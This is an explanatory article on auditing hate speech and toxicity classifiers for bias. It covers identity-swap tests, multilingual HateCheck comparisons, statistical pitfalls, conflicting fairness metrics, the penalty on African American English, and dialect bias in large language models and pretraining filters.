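An identity-swap test changes only the group named in a sentence and checks whether the classifier's output changes. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of classifiers that treat "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless. An auditor can swap groups in thousands of posts and average the change in score. The test needs no reference labels, as long as both versions of each post deserve the same label.

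Swapping the group named in a post can change its meaning, so the two versions often deserve different scores. "Black lives matter" is a slogan against racism, but white supremacists have used "White lives matter" as a reply to it. "Of course she can't park, she's a woman" relies on a stereotype that has no equivalent about men. A classifier that scored both versions alike would be wrong about one of them, yet it would pass a test that checks only whether the scores match. A classifier that flagged every post would also pass.

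Wang and Song reduced the problem by using only the 421 HateCheck templates that have the same label for all seven groups. Of these, 325 are hateful. For each template, they compared a model's error on one group (1 if wrong, 0 if right) with its average error on the other six:

excess error for group g = average over templates of (error on g − mean error on the other six groups)

Hy4 Preview, one of the four models, missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women, or 9.2%. Its average miss rate for the other groups was about 0.9%, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. The gap for DeepSeek Flash was 4.4 points, and the other two models had smaller gaps or none.

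On the full HateCheck suite, some groups seemed to suffer more false positives, but most of this difference vanished in a comparison of sentences that were identical except for the group named. The suite includes reclaimed slurs only for some groups, so the harmless cases for the other groups were easier to classify. An auditor who compared the groups' overall false positive rates would have mistaken a difference between test cases for a bias in the model.

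Even in these templates, changing the group can change a statement's meaning. For example, Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you", which may express dislike of one woman. The same sentence about trans people refers more clearly to the group. In 22 of the 30 missed cases, Hy4's explanation described the statement as personal or not targeting a group, although the model identified a group attack when the same sentence named another group. But Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is clearly about women as a group. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap.

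### Comparing eleven languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) used HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck to compare languages instead of groups. Sabadin and Harding founded Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and Kingston advises it. They have a commercial interest in their argument that moderation should judge messages by what they do rather than by their words, but they used public data and tested none of Tuteliq's products.

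One study tested a word list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, all open, in eleven languages. Each system had to rank implicit hate, which contains no slurs or explicit insults, above harmless cases that resemble hate speech, such as condemnations that quote it. The study compared each system's AUC with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same cases. These measures are comparable because the AUC of a yes-or-no decision equals its balanced accuracy.

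In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system fell reliably short of the native speakers. These are some of the results for the two larger guard models, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard:

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged (%) | Qwen3Guard: hate missed (%) | Qwen3Guard: AUC | PolyGuard: harmless flagged (%) | PolyGuard: hate missed (%) | PolyGuard: AUC | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
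| English | 26.2 | 8.6 | 0.84 | 60.7 | 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| German | 31.0 | 15.9 | 0.78 | 65.4 | 5.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 30.3 | 12.1 | 0.80 | 63.0 | 5.0 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 28.7 | 63.4 | 0.59 | 69.0 | 15.9 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9 | 77.1 | 0.54 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Both models miss more hate speech in Hindi than in any other language, but an auditor who looked only at false positives would conclude that they treat Hindi best. The differences between languages were also larger in bigger models. Qwen3Guard 8B had a much higher AUC than the 0.6-billion-parameter version in nine languages, but its AUC was barely higher in Arabic and no higher in Hindi.

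Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless cases as hateful. These exceptions are better evidence of how contested the cases are than of how well the models understand them.

Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems decide largely by surface form. Their test supports this conclusion less firmly than it supports the ranking of languages. The hateful and harmless cases are not matched pairs, and a model may fail in Arabic because its Arabic is weak, not because it relies on surface form. The guard models were also tested outside their intended task of judging requests to chatbots.

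### Why the worst group always looks bad

Some language must come last even if a classifier serves all of them equally well. Suppose the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and the auditor tests 100 independent cases per language. Each measured rate then has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such rates are about 3.1 standard errors apart on average, so the auditor should expect a gap of about 9 points from chance alone. Sabadin and colleagues' simulations gave these expected gaps in percentage points:

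| Groups compared | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Resampling the data many times and recalculating the gap, a common way to get a margin of error, works poorly here. In simulations with a true gap of 10 points, the resulting 95% intervals contained that gap only 64% to 76% of the time. Sabadin and colleagues instead recommend shuffling the results between groups, recalculating the gap after each shuffle, and comparing the real gap with the gaps produced by chance.

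Cases from the same template should stay together during the shuffling, because a classifier that fails on one version will often fail on the others. Each language had about 140 cases of implicit hate but only about 20 templates, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as for independent cases. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the gap in missed hate between Hindi and English was 68.6 points, far more than the 23.5 expected by chance. Its gap in false positives was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected, so there is no good evidence that it over-flags some languages more than others.

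An auditor needs about 200 independent cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group has an error rate of 20% when the others have 10%. If that group's error rate is 15%, the auditor needs about 800 per group.

### When fairness measures conflict

Even with unlimited data, a classifier can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. In Borkan's real comments, 28.4% of those that mentioned gay people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments and flags 5% of harmless ones in both sets:

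| | Comments that mention gay people | All comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic (%) | 28.4 | 8.0 |
| Recall (%) | 80 | 80 |
| False positive rate (%) | 5 | 5 |
| Precision (%) | 86 | 58 |
| Share flagged (%) | 26 | 11 |

The error rates are equal, but precision and the share of comments flagged are not. The earlier formula for precision shows why. With recall r, false positive rate f and prevalence p, it can be rewritten as:

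precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × p / (1 − p)

If a classifier catches the same share of toxic comments and flags the same share of harmless ones for two groups, but toxic comments are more common in one group, its precision must differ between them unless it makes no false positives. To lower precision to 58% for comments that mention gay people while still catching 80% of the toxic ones, the classifier would have to flag about 23% of the harmless ones. Equalizing precision this way would mean wrongly flagging more people who write harmless comments about being gay.

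Auditors should choose a measure that fits the harm they are testing for. They can use the false positive rate for wrongful removals, the false negative rate for missed attacks, and precision for the time moderators spend reading harmless posts. They should choose their main measure before they see the results, since otherwise they could pick whichever one makes the classifier look best.

### Bias in the reference labels

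The error rates and AUCs in these tests are calculated as if the reference labels were correct. Suppose 1,000 posts mention a group, 900 of them harmless and 100 hateful, but the annotators wrongly label 90 of the harmless posts as hateful. A classifier that reproduces their labels exactly has no measured errors and an AUC of 1, although it flags 10% of the harmless posts. A better classifier that flags only the 100 hateful posts appears to miss 90 of 190 hateful posts, a false negative rate of 47%, so the audit would favour the biased classifier.

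Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics assume reliable labels. They collected many ratings per comment to reduce the problem, but this doesn't help if most annotators make the same mistake. In their survey of toxic speech detection, Garg and colleagues warn that test sets labelled by people can carry both annotation and sampling bias. Test cases written for an audit, such as HateCheck's, have clearer right answers, but their writers still decide what those answers are. An identity swap could reveal a bias learned from the annotators' shared mistake if the classifier didn't flag the same sentences when they named another group, but not if the annotators had made that mistake about every group. The auditor would need people who know how the group talks to relabel the harmless-looking posts that the classifier flagged, without seeing the old labels or the classifier's scores.

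## Where does the penalty on African American English come from?

African American English (AAE) has its own grammar and vocabulary. "He be working out", for example, means that he works out regularly, and "finna" means "about to". Classifiers flag posts in AAE more often than other posts, and researchers have studied this bias more closely than most. They have attributed it to keyword searches, annotators who don't know the dialect, and models that react to single words. There is evidence for all three, but the main studies each tested only one or two of them, and some of their headline figures are based on very few tweets.

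### How large is the gap?

Twitter doesn't record a user's race or dialect, so most of this research infers dialect with the same program. Its makers matched about 59 million American tweets to census figures for the neighbourhoods they came from. The program learned which words are typical of areas with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents, and it estimates how much of a new tweet's language belongs to each category. Researchers often count a tweet as AAE if the estimate for the Black category is above 80%. They compare these tweets with those that meet the same threshold for the white category, called white-aligned English.

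Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, compared these estimates with the labels in two datasets. Higher AAE estimates correlated with the "offensive" label in Davidson's data (r = 0.42) and the "abusive" label in Founta's (r = 0.35). The correlations with the hate speech labels were much weaker (r = −0.06 in Davidson's data and 0.14 in Founta's).

The researchers then trained a neural classifier on each dataset and ran it on tweets from two other collections. One had inferred dialects, and the other came from survey participants who had stated their race. The average probabilities that the classifiers gave to the "offensive" or "abusive" class were:

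| Training data | AAE tweets (%) | White-aligned tweets (%) | Tweets by African Americans (%) | Tweets by white people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (offensive) | 38.7 | 18.5 | 20.0 | 13.5 |
| Founta (abusive) | 24.6 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 7.4 |

In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found similar gaps with simpler classifiers. They trained a word-based classifier on each of five datasets: Davidson's, Founta's, Waseem and Hovy's, one that Waseem had partly relabelled with the help of activists, and a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues. They then applied each classifier to 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly wrote in white-aligned English.

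| Training data | Class | AAE users' tweets in this class (%) | White-aligned users' tweets (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | sexism | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Waseem | sexism | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Davidson | hate speech | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Davidson | offensive | 17.3 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | harassment | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Founta | hateful | 11.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Founta | abusive | 17.8 | 8.0 | 2.2 |

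Racism in Waseem and Hovy's data was the only class that a classifier clearly assigned less often to AAE users' tweets (0.1%) than to the other tweets (0.3%). The classifiers used no pretrained model or word embeddings, so pretraining cannot have caused these gaps.

### What the comparison takes for granted

The program relies on words and can give a high AAE estimate on very little evidence, such as 90% for the one-word tweet "Smh" (short for "shaking my head"). It is also a rough guide to race, because many African Americans don't write in AAE and some people who do are not African American. Among the survey participants, the AAE estimate correlated only weakly with being African American (r = 0.21). In the first row of Sap's table, AAE tweets had about 2.1 times the offensive probability of white-aligned ones, but tweets by African Americans had only about 1.5 times that of tweets by white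 people. An auditor who used the dialect gap to measure the racial gap would therefore overstate the racial gap.

If "n*gga" raises both the AAE estimate and the hate score, some of the gap also comes from how the researchers chose the tweets. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the program may amplify the differences for this reason.

Both studies also treat a gap in flags as a sign of bias, which assumes that tweets in the two dialects are equally likely to deserve flagging. For hate speech, an error in this assumption would matter little because so few tweets are hateful, only 0.4% of the random English tweets in HateDay. Even if 1% of AAE users' tweets were hateful and none of the white-aligned users' tweets were, the classifier trained on Davidson's data would have wrongly flagged at least 3.9% of the AAE users' tweets and 1.9% of the white-aligned users' tweets.

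The assumption matters far more for the "offensive" class. AAE users' tweets contained "n*gga" 15 times as often as the other tweets, and "b*tch" about three times as often. If the definition of offensive includes all profanity, AAE users' tweets would be offensive more often, and the fault would lie in using that definition to remove posts.

False positive rates do not require the assumption about equal rates, but they depend on the reference labels. Among held-out tweets from Davidson's dataset that annotators had not labelled "offensive", Sap's classifier gave that label to 46.3% of the AAE tweets and 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The tweets not labelled "offensive" include those labelled hate speech, so these percentages are not the shares of harmless tweets flagged.

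*Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (Halevy, Harris and colleagues, 2021) counted 4,878 AAE tweets in Davidson's dataset, using a lower cut-off of 60%. Annotators had labelled about 94% of them offensive, 4% hateful and 2% harmless. Sap's test set was 15% of the dataset, so at this cut-off it would have about 44 AAE tweets not labelled offensive, of which perhaps 15 were labelled harmless. The 46.3% may be due as much to confusion between hate speech and offensive language as to false alarms about harmless tweets.

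Halevy's team built a repaired system that sends any AAE tweet flagged by an ordinary classifier to a second classifier trained on AAE. The team's own test set had about 13 harmless AAE tweets. BERT flagged 31% of them on average and the repaired system flagged 26%, a difference of less than one tweet. The team also divided the share of AAE tweets flagged by the share of other tweets flagged, a ratio that needs no reference labels. It fell only from 1.23 to 1.22.

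### Did the search cause it?

By Halevy's count, about 20% of the tweets in Davidson's dataset were in African American English (AAE), compared with 1.4% in Founta's dataset, which came mostly from a random sample. Davidson and colleagues explain that their search collected too many tweets by AAE speakers because some of the Hatebase terms associated with those speakers were more common on Twitter than the other terms. The search also collected only tweets that contained a Hatebase term. The training data therefore included plenty of AAE but almost no ordinary conversation in it, much as the training data for Dixon's model included too few harmless comments containing "gay".

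The gap seems smaller in ordinary tweets. When Sap's team ran Perspective API in December 2018, its toxicity scores correlated with the AAE estimate at 0.31 in Davidson's data and 0.45 in Founta's, but at only 0.06 in 100,000 random tweets. Part of this drop occurs because a correlation shrinks when one group is rare.

But the search can't easily explain the gap in Founta's data, where annotators labelled 84% of the AAE tweets hateful or abusive, compared with 26% of the white-aligned ones. Sampling may still have contributed, because the dataset's makers chose an eighth of the tweets for negative sentiment and offensive words, and that eighth is several times larger than the full set of 1,265 AAE tweets. To find out, an auditor would need to know which tweets were sampled at random.

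A shortage of AAE in the training data is another possible cause. Ghimire (2025) proposes this in *How AI Fails* after testing toxic-bert, a version of BERT, on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for AAE and 0.15 for standard English, and the average "identity hate" score was 0.046 for AAE and 0.005 for standard English. The model was trained on Wikipedia comments, so keyword searches for tweets cannot explain these gaps. However, Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless and did not control for swearing.

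Sabadin and colleagues doubt that a scarcity of AAE data is the whole problem, since AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data. Results from the word-based classifiers support that doubt, because the dataset with the most AAE produced some of the largest gaps. We would expect this if nearly all the AAE examples were labeled toxic.

### Did the annotators misread the dialect?

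Sap's team tested this with 1,351 tweets from the two datasets, chosen to cover both dialects and all kinds of label. Three separate groups of crowdworkers each rated every tweet five times. The control group saw only the tweet, the second group also saw its inferred dialect, and the third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. Workers said whether the tweet could offend anyone, and the team scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

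For AAE tweets, the mean offensiveness rating was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 both for workers who saw the dialect and for those who saw the writer's likely race. The share of "yes" answers was 42.5% in the control group, 33.1% for workers who saw the dialect, and 30.1% for those who saw the likely race. Workers rated the tweets as less offensive to them personally only if they saw the likely race (0.25, compared with 0.33 in the control group).

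The experiment shows that the same tweets can get different labels when the task changes, but not that ignorance of the dialect caused the original labels. The extra instructions also told workers that "n*gga" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE, so workers may have learned something about the dialect or simply followed a rule. Sap and colleagues point out that workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

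Separating these explanations would take two more groups, one told the dialect but not given the rule about words, and one given the rule but not told the dialect. The results for white-aligned tweets would also help, since a general reluctance to call anything offensive should lower those ratings too.

In their survey, Garg and colleagues warn that priming can reinforce annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them. Sap's team did not train a classifier on the new labels, so they could not measure how much a fall of 0.11 in the mean rating would reduce the gap in flags.

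Other evidence points to the annotators too. Almost half of Founta's crowdworkers were in Venezuela, and Davidson and colleagues question whether they all understood English well enough for the task. Halevy's team reviewed the 17 AAE tweets that their repaired system got wrong in one run and thought six were mislabelled. Five of the six were harmless tweets labelled toxic, including one about eating cottage cheese in the ghetto. The sample is small, and it is unusual because labels are most likely to be wrong on tweets where a classifier and an annotator disagree.

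Replacing crowdworkers with people who care about racism may not be enough. The classifier trained on the activists' labels put AAE users' tweets in the "sexism" class twice as often as other tweets. An annotator can oppose racism without knowing the dialect. Beliefs matter too, since Sap and colleagues later found that conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive.

### Is it only a few words?

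AAE speakers use some words in ways that other people find offensive. "Ass" can stand for a person, as in "I saw his ass yesterday", which means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

To find words that might be responsible for the correlations, Sap's team removed all tweets containing a given word and recalculated. Without tweets containing "n*gga" or "n*ggas", the correlation between AAE and the "hateful" label in Founta's data fell from 0.14 to 0.05, so these two spellings account for most of it. But the correlation with "abusive" rose slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38. No single word explained the link with the milder labels.

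Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber instead compared only tweets that contained the same word. Most gaps shrank and a few reversed, but many remained, and they concluded that more innocuous features of AAE may also count against it. Their results for two of the classifiers were:

| Training data | Word in the tweet | Class | AAE users (%) | White-aligned users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | n*gga | hate speech | 57.8 | 64.5 |
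| Davidson | n*gga | offensive | 41.8 | 34.7 |
| Founta | n*gga | hateful | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Founta | n*gga | abusive | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| Founta | b*tch | hateful | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Founta | b*tch | abusive | 92.5 | 96.8 |

Across the two classes combined, the classifier flagged more than 99% of both groups' tweets in every pair of rows. Dialect affected which label a tweet got, as the ratio of 2.7 for "hateful" tweets with "b*tch" shows, but the word alone was enough to get it flagged. The difference in labels still matters if a platform punishes hate speech more severely. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data provides better evidence of a remaining gap, since it labeled 14.7% of AAE users' tweets with "n*gga" sexist, compared with 10.0% of the other group's.

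But the two words can't explain most of the overall gap. The classifier trained on Davidson's data flagged 22.2% of AAE users' tweets as hateful or offensive and 8.4% of the others, a difference of 13.8 percentage points. "N*gga" occurred in 2.25% of AAE users' tweets and 0.15% of the others, and "b*tch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flags every tweet containing these words, they account for at most 3.3 points of that difference. About three quarters of it must come from other swear words, other features of the dialect or a real difference in abuse.

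### Taking out the swear words

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of profanity and grammar. They trained BERT on Davidson's and Founta's data and applied it to 50,000 tweets with an AAE estimate of at least 90%. They replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, such as "man" for "n*gga", and classified both versions.

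| Classifier and label | Original tweets (%) | Reworded tweets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, offensive | 96.2 | 64.1 |
| Davidson, hate speech | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Founta, abusive | 67.8 | 51.0 |
| Founta, hateful | 27.9 | 5.5 |

Harris and colleagues summarise this as a reduction of roughly 20% to 30%. These are percentage points for separate classes, and they apply only to tweets that contained swear words. Counting both classes, the first classifier flagged 66.0% of these tweets after rewording, down from 98.6%, and the second flagged 56.5%, down from 95.7%. The reworded tweets were only about an eighth of the 50,000 collected, so rewording them would have lowered the share of all tweets that the first classifier flagged from 29.4% to about 25.4%.

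The tweets that the classifier still flagged don't prove that something besides profanity triggers it, because only 78% of the 50 reworded tweets the researchers checked by hand had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. Bose, Pandey and Fund (2023), in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, repeated the experiment and confirmed that removing swear words reduced the number of flags, but found that the size of the effect depended heavily on the replacement dictionary. They had to make their own dictionary because they couldn't reconstruct the original from its description.

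To study grammar, Harris's team listed phrases for four features, such as "he be" for habitual actions and "don't never" for double negatives. The first classifier labeled 25% to 29% of the tweets with each feature offensive, close to the 28% for all African American English tweets. The differences were similarly small for the second classifier.

All 50,000 tweets were in AAE, so this finding shows only that a tweet with "he be" fares no worse than other AAE tweets. The study didn't test how the same tweet would fare in standard English, a comparison that the researchers recommend for future work. The finding is also limited because the lists include words that many other Americans use, such as "wanna", and only 138 tweets matched the list with double negatives.

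The profanity result has the same limitation. The study did not reword any white-aligned tweets, and removing their swear words would presumably reduce flags too. The result therefore measures how much profanity raises scores within AAE, not how much it contributes to the gap between dialects.

*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, Nery and colleagues, 2024) compared texts with and without AAE expressions and found no significant difference in results after excluding texts with swear words. On 500 tweets, a fifth of those without AAE expressions scored above 0.25 on Perspective, while a fifth of those with at least one scored above about 0.55. Spelling can also affect scores. "I can't forget you" scored 0.03 on Detoxify and "Cant fuhgit you" scored 0.76, compared with 0.02 and 0.53 on a version designed to be less biased.

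That pair is only an illustration, and a model might mistake "fuhgit" for a disguised swear word. The study's list of expressions, taken from a dictionary with more than 1,800 entries, is also a doubtful measure of dialect. White speakers interviewed in Ohio used an average of 480 listed expressions per interview, compared with 434 in interviews with African Americans. The study is therefore weak evidence against Harris's result, and the two may not conflict, because profanity can raise scores in every dialect while spelling and other words maintain the gap between dialects.

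### Why did relabelling do more than debiasing?

Debiasing should help if the model learned a shortcut from accurate labels, while relabelling should help if the labels themselves penalise African American English. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared these remedies on Founta's data.

The automated methods all leave the labels unchanged. One pairs the main classifier with a deliberately simple model that predicts toxicity from dialect alone, so that learning the same association reduces the main classifier's training error by less. Others filter the training data, for instance by removing tweets that are too easy to classify.

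The alternative was to correct labels automatically. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to translate AAE tweets into white-aligned English, and changed a tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier classified the translation as harmless. This changed 954 labels. The false positive rate on AAE tweets fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, and the gap between the shares of tweets flagged from African American and white authors fell from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues found the automated debiasing methods less effective than relabelling. Xia and colleagues had tried adversarial training on the same dataset, and it also brought only a modest improvement.

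The penalty likely persists after debiasing because the debiased model is still trained to reproduce the annotators' labels. If annotators wrongly marked most African American English tweets containing "ass" as abusive, a model with no information about dialect can still learn to flag "ass".

This supports the view that annotation contributes to the penalty, but it doesn't measure how much. The corrections only changed labels on AAE tweets from toxic to harmless, so a classifier trained on them would probably flag fewer AAE tweets even if some of the changes were mistakes. GPT-3 may have removed real abuse in translation, and the classifier that judged the translations had learned from the original labels. About two thirds of the gap between tweets by Black and white authors remained, and it is unknown whether this was due to bad labels that the method missed, the choice of tweets or real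 differences.

### Do newer systems still do it?

Most of the studies trying to explain the penalty used models from 2019 to 2022. Later tests suggest that it has not disappeared, but they provide less evidence about its cause. Ghimire's 2025 results come from an old model that people still use, though its developers now recommend a successor. The newer systems that Chance and Chang tested performed poorly on slurs that Black communities have reclaimed, but a system could handle those words well and still misjudge AAE spelling or grammar.

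People may struggle to agree on better labels for such words. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that attitudes towards reclaimed language vary within communities and that automated moderation misses this variation. Asking AAE speakers to label posts would reduce errors due to ignorance, but it wouldn't produce a single right answer for every post.

Large language models also have dialect biases from pretraining, so a platform that replaces its old classifier with one can't assume the penalty will go away.

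### An experiment that would separate the causes

An auditor could vary the search, the annotators and the model in one experiment. The auditor would first recruit people who say they write in AAE and people who say they don't, and get permission to use their posts. This avoids guessing anyone's dialect from the words that the classifier will later score.

The auditor then collects two training sets, one by searching for slurs and swear words and a large one at random. AAE speakers and ordinary crowdworkers label every post in both sets under the same instructions. Finally, the auditor trains a word-based classifier and a pretrained one on each combination of training set and labels, using several random seeds. The auditor sets the thresholds so that every version flags the same share of a common set of posts.

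For the main test, the auditor uses new, randomly chosen posts that both groups of annotators consider harmless, so that disputed labels can't cause the gap between dialects. With 2,000 posts in each dialect and false positive rates near 10%, the difference between the two rates has a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Disputed posts need a separate analysis because the annotators' judgement matters most there.

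Suppose the false positive rate is higher for AAE by these invented amounts, in percentage points:

| Training posts | Labels from | Word-based model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | crowdworkers | 16 | 14 |
| Keyword search | AAE speakers | 11 | 9 |
| Random | crowdworkers | 12 | 10 |
| Random | AAE speakers | 3 | 1 |

Changing the model reduces the gap by 2 points in every row. Changing the annotators reduces it by 5 points when the posts come from the keyword search and by 9 when they are chosen at random, perhaps because even good labels can't make up for the harmless AAE posts that the search left out. When the effects depend on each other like this, the auditor can't assign a fixed share of the gap to the search or the annotators, but can still say that replacing both would reduce the gap far more than replacing either one alone.

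A further test can show whether profanity or grammar raises the trained models' scores. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) provides 17,479 real AAE tweets with standard English versions, checked by three native speakers. For pairs with swear words, the auditor can make a milder copy of each version and run all four texts through each classifier. If the score gap between the dialects closes in the milder copies, profanity was responsible. If "She at the library studying" still scores higher than "She is at the library studying", the classifier is penalising the grammar.

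## Do large language models bring the same biases when they label or moderate?

A platform can have a large language model label the posts that train a smaller classifier, or have it moderate posts directly. More platforms now face this choice because, as Chance and Chang note, Perspective is closing. Bias can enter a language model at the same three stages as in an ordinary classifier, but the platform controls less of the process:

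| Stage | Ordinary classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | posts found by keyword, topic or author | web text that passed the filters for pretraining data |
| Labelling | hate speech labels from annotators | ratings of the model's answers, and later the labels that the model itself writes |
| Learning | training on the reference labels | further training on the ratings, then a prompt that states the policy |

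A platform can rewrite the prompt in minutes. It can't change the pretraining text, and it seldom knows what is in it.

### Dialect and names in 19 models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations between January and March 2026. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. None of the questions was about hate speech. The closest were whether a message was toxic and whether it was angry, and most of the others concerned the writer's character or abilities.

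For the dialect experiment, Törnberg wrote 15 short self-introductions and 20 messages expressing confrontation or frustration. Each had a standard English version and an AAE version with nine grammatical features applied, such as habitual "be" and "ain't". The models answered yes or no about each text without being told its dialect. The gap is the share of "yes" answers for AAE minus the share for standard English.

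| Question | Average gap (percentage points) | Models with a gap in this direction | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77.4 | 19 | 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −68.8 | 19 | 19 |
| Hireable? | −30.5 | 19 | 14 |
| Intelligent? | −17.9 | 16 | 11 |
| Angry? | +15.3 | 19 | 9 |
| Toxic? | +9.1 | 18 | – |

The toxicity gap matters most for moderation. The models gave about nine more "toxic" answers per 100 messages when the same content was written in AAE. Because the content was matched, this is better evidence of bias than a comparison of different tweets in each dialect. But the messages were confrontational, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary posts. All the models also read the same 20 pairs. If the AAE version of a few messages was harsher, that would push every model in the same direction, so agreement among 18 of the 19 models is weaker evidence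 than the same result from 19 independent experiments.

In the other experiment, Törnberg inserted names typical of different ethnic groups into 211 short introductions and asked the models 39 questions, which produced about four million answers. The names had much smaller effects. Black names raised the share of "aggressive" answers in 18 models, but the average increase was only 1.2 points, and it was significant in just one model. They lowered the share of "self-disciplined" answers by 6 points, while Arab names raised the share of "hireable" answers by 7.6 points.

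Only 116 of 2,964 tests of names were significant, compared with 121 of 304 tests of dialect. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the bias that is easiest to spot, such as marking down job applicants with minority names. An auditor who swapped only names would have missed most of the bias.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) also found that stated identity and dialect affect models differently, though it studied text generation, not moderation. Two small models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, refused more requests when users said they were Black, but refused almost none when users wrote in AAE instead.

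Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, tested both signals on hate speech. They took 3,000 sentences and either stated the speaker's ethnicity ("The Indian person said...") or had Llama-3-8B rewrite the sentence in a dialect. They then counted how often a model's label changed. The results for two of the five ethnicities, in per cent, were:

| Model | African American, stated | African American, dialect | British, stated | British, dialect |
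|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.7 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 10.5 |

Dialect changed more labels than stated ethnicity did in every model except the smallest. But British dialect changed about as many as African American English did, so much of the effect probably comes from rewriting the sentence, whatever the dialect. Some rewrites also changed the meaning. In one, a wish to shoot children became a wish to give them a "good ol' fashioned British bashing".

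The direction of the label changes is better evidence of bias than their number. Malik and colleagues report that sentences first labelled harmless were more likely to be relabelled "hateful" when given African American or Jamaican markers than when given the others.

### How filters remove dialect from pretraining data

One possible cause is that models are trained on little ordinary AAE. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 public collections of pretraining text for AAE, using the word-based program that most studies of AAE tweets use. The program classed between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents as AAE in the collections meant to cover everyday language.

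Filtering is part of the reason. The makers of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, removed every page that contained a word on a block list. Deas and colleagues found that this step cut the number of AAE documents by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604. The whole collection shrank by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million.

They also ran 16 newer filters, which use models to judge a text's language, toxicity or quality, on documents in both dialects. Thirteen gave AAE documents lower average scores, which makes removal more likely. But the documents were not matched for content, and the AAE ones were shorter on average, so length or subject may have affected some of the scores.

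The program also labels many documents as AAE that are not. Three AAE speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample from C4 and saw features of the dialect in only 45% of the texts that the program rated 50% to 60% likely to be AAE, and in only 23% of those it rated above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The 37% figure may therefore overstate how much real AAE the block list removed, but the program's counts also overstate how much AAE the collections contain.

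The AAE text that remains after filtering is often a poor sample of how people talk. About 12% of the AAE documents in the filtered version of C4 overlapped with hip hop lyrics. Annotators thought 51% of the texts that showed features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were advertisements by companies imitating the dialect.

These filters could create a feedback loop:

1. People label harmless AAE posts as toxic.
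2. A toxicity filter trained on their labels removes AAE from pretraining data.
3. A language model trained on what remains sees little everyday AAE.
4. The model labels harmless AAE posts as toxic.
5. Developers use its labels to train the next filter.

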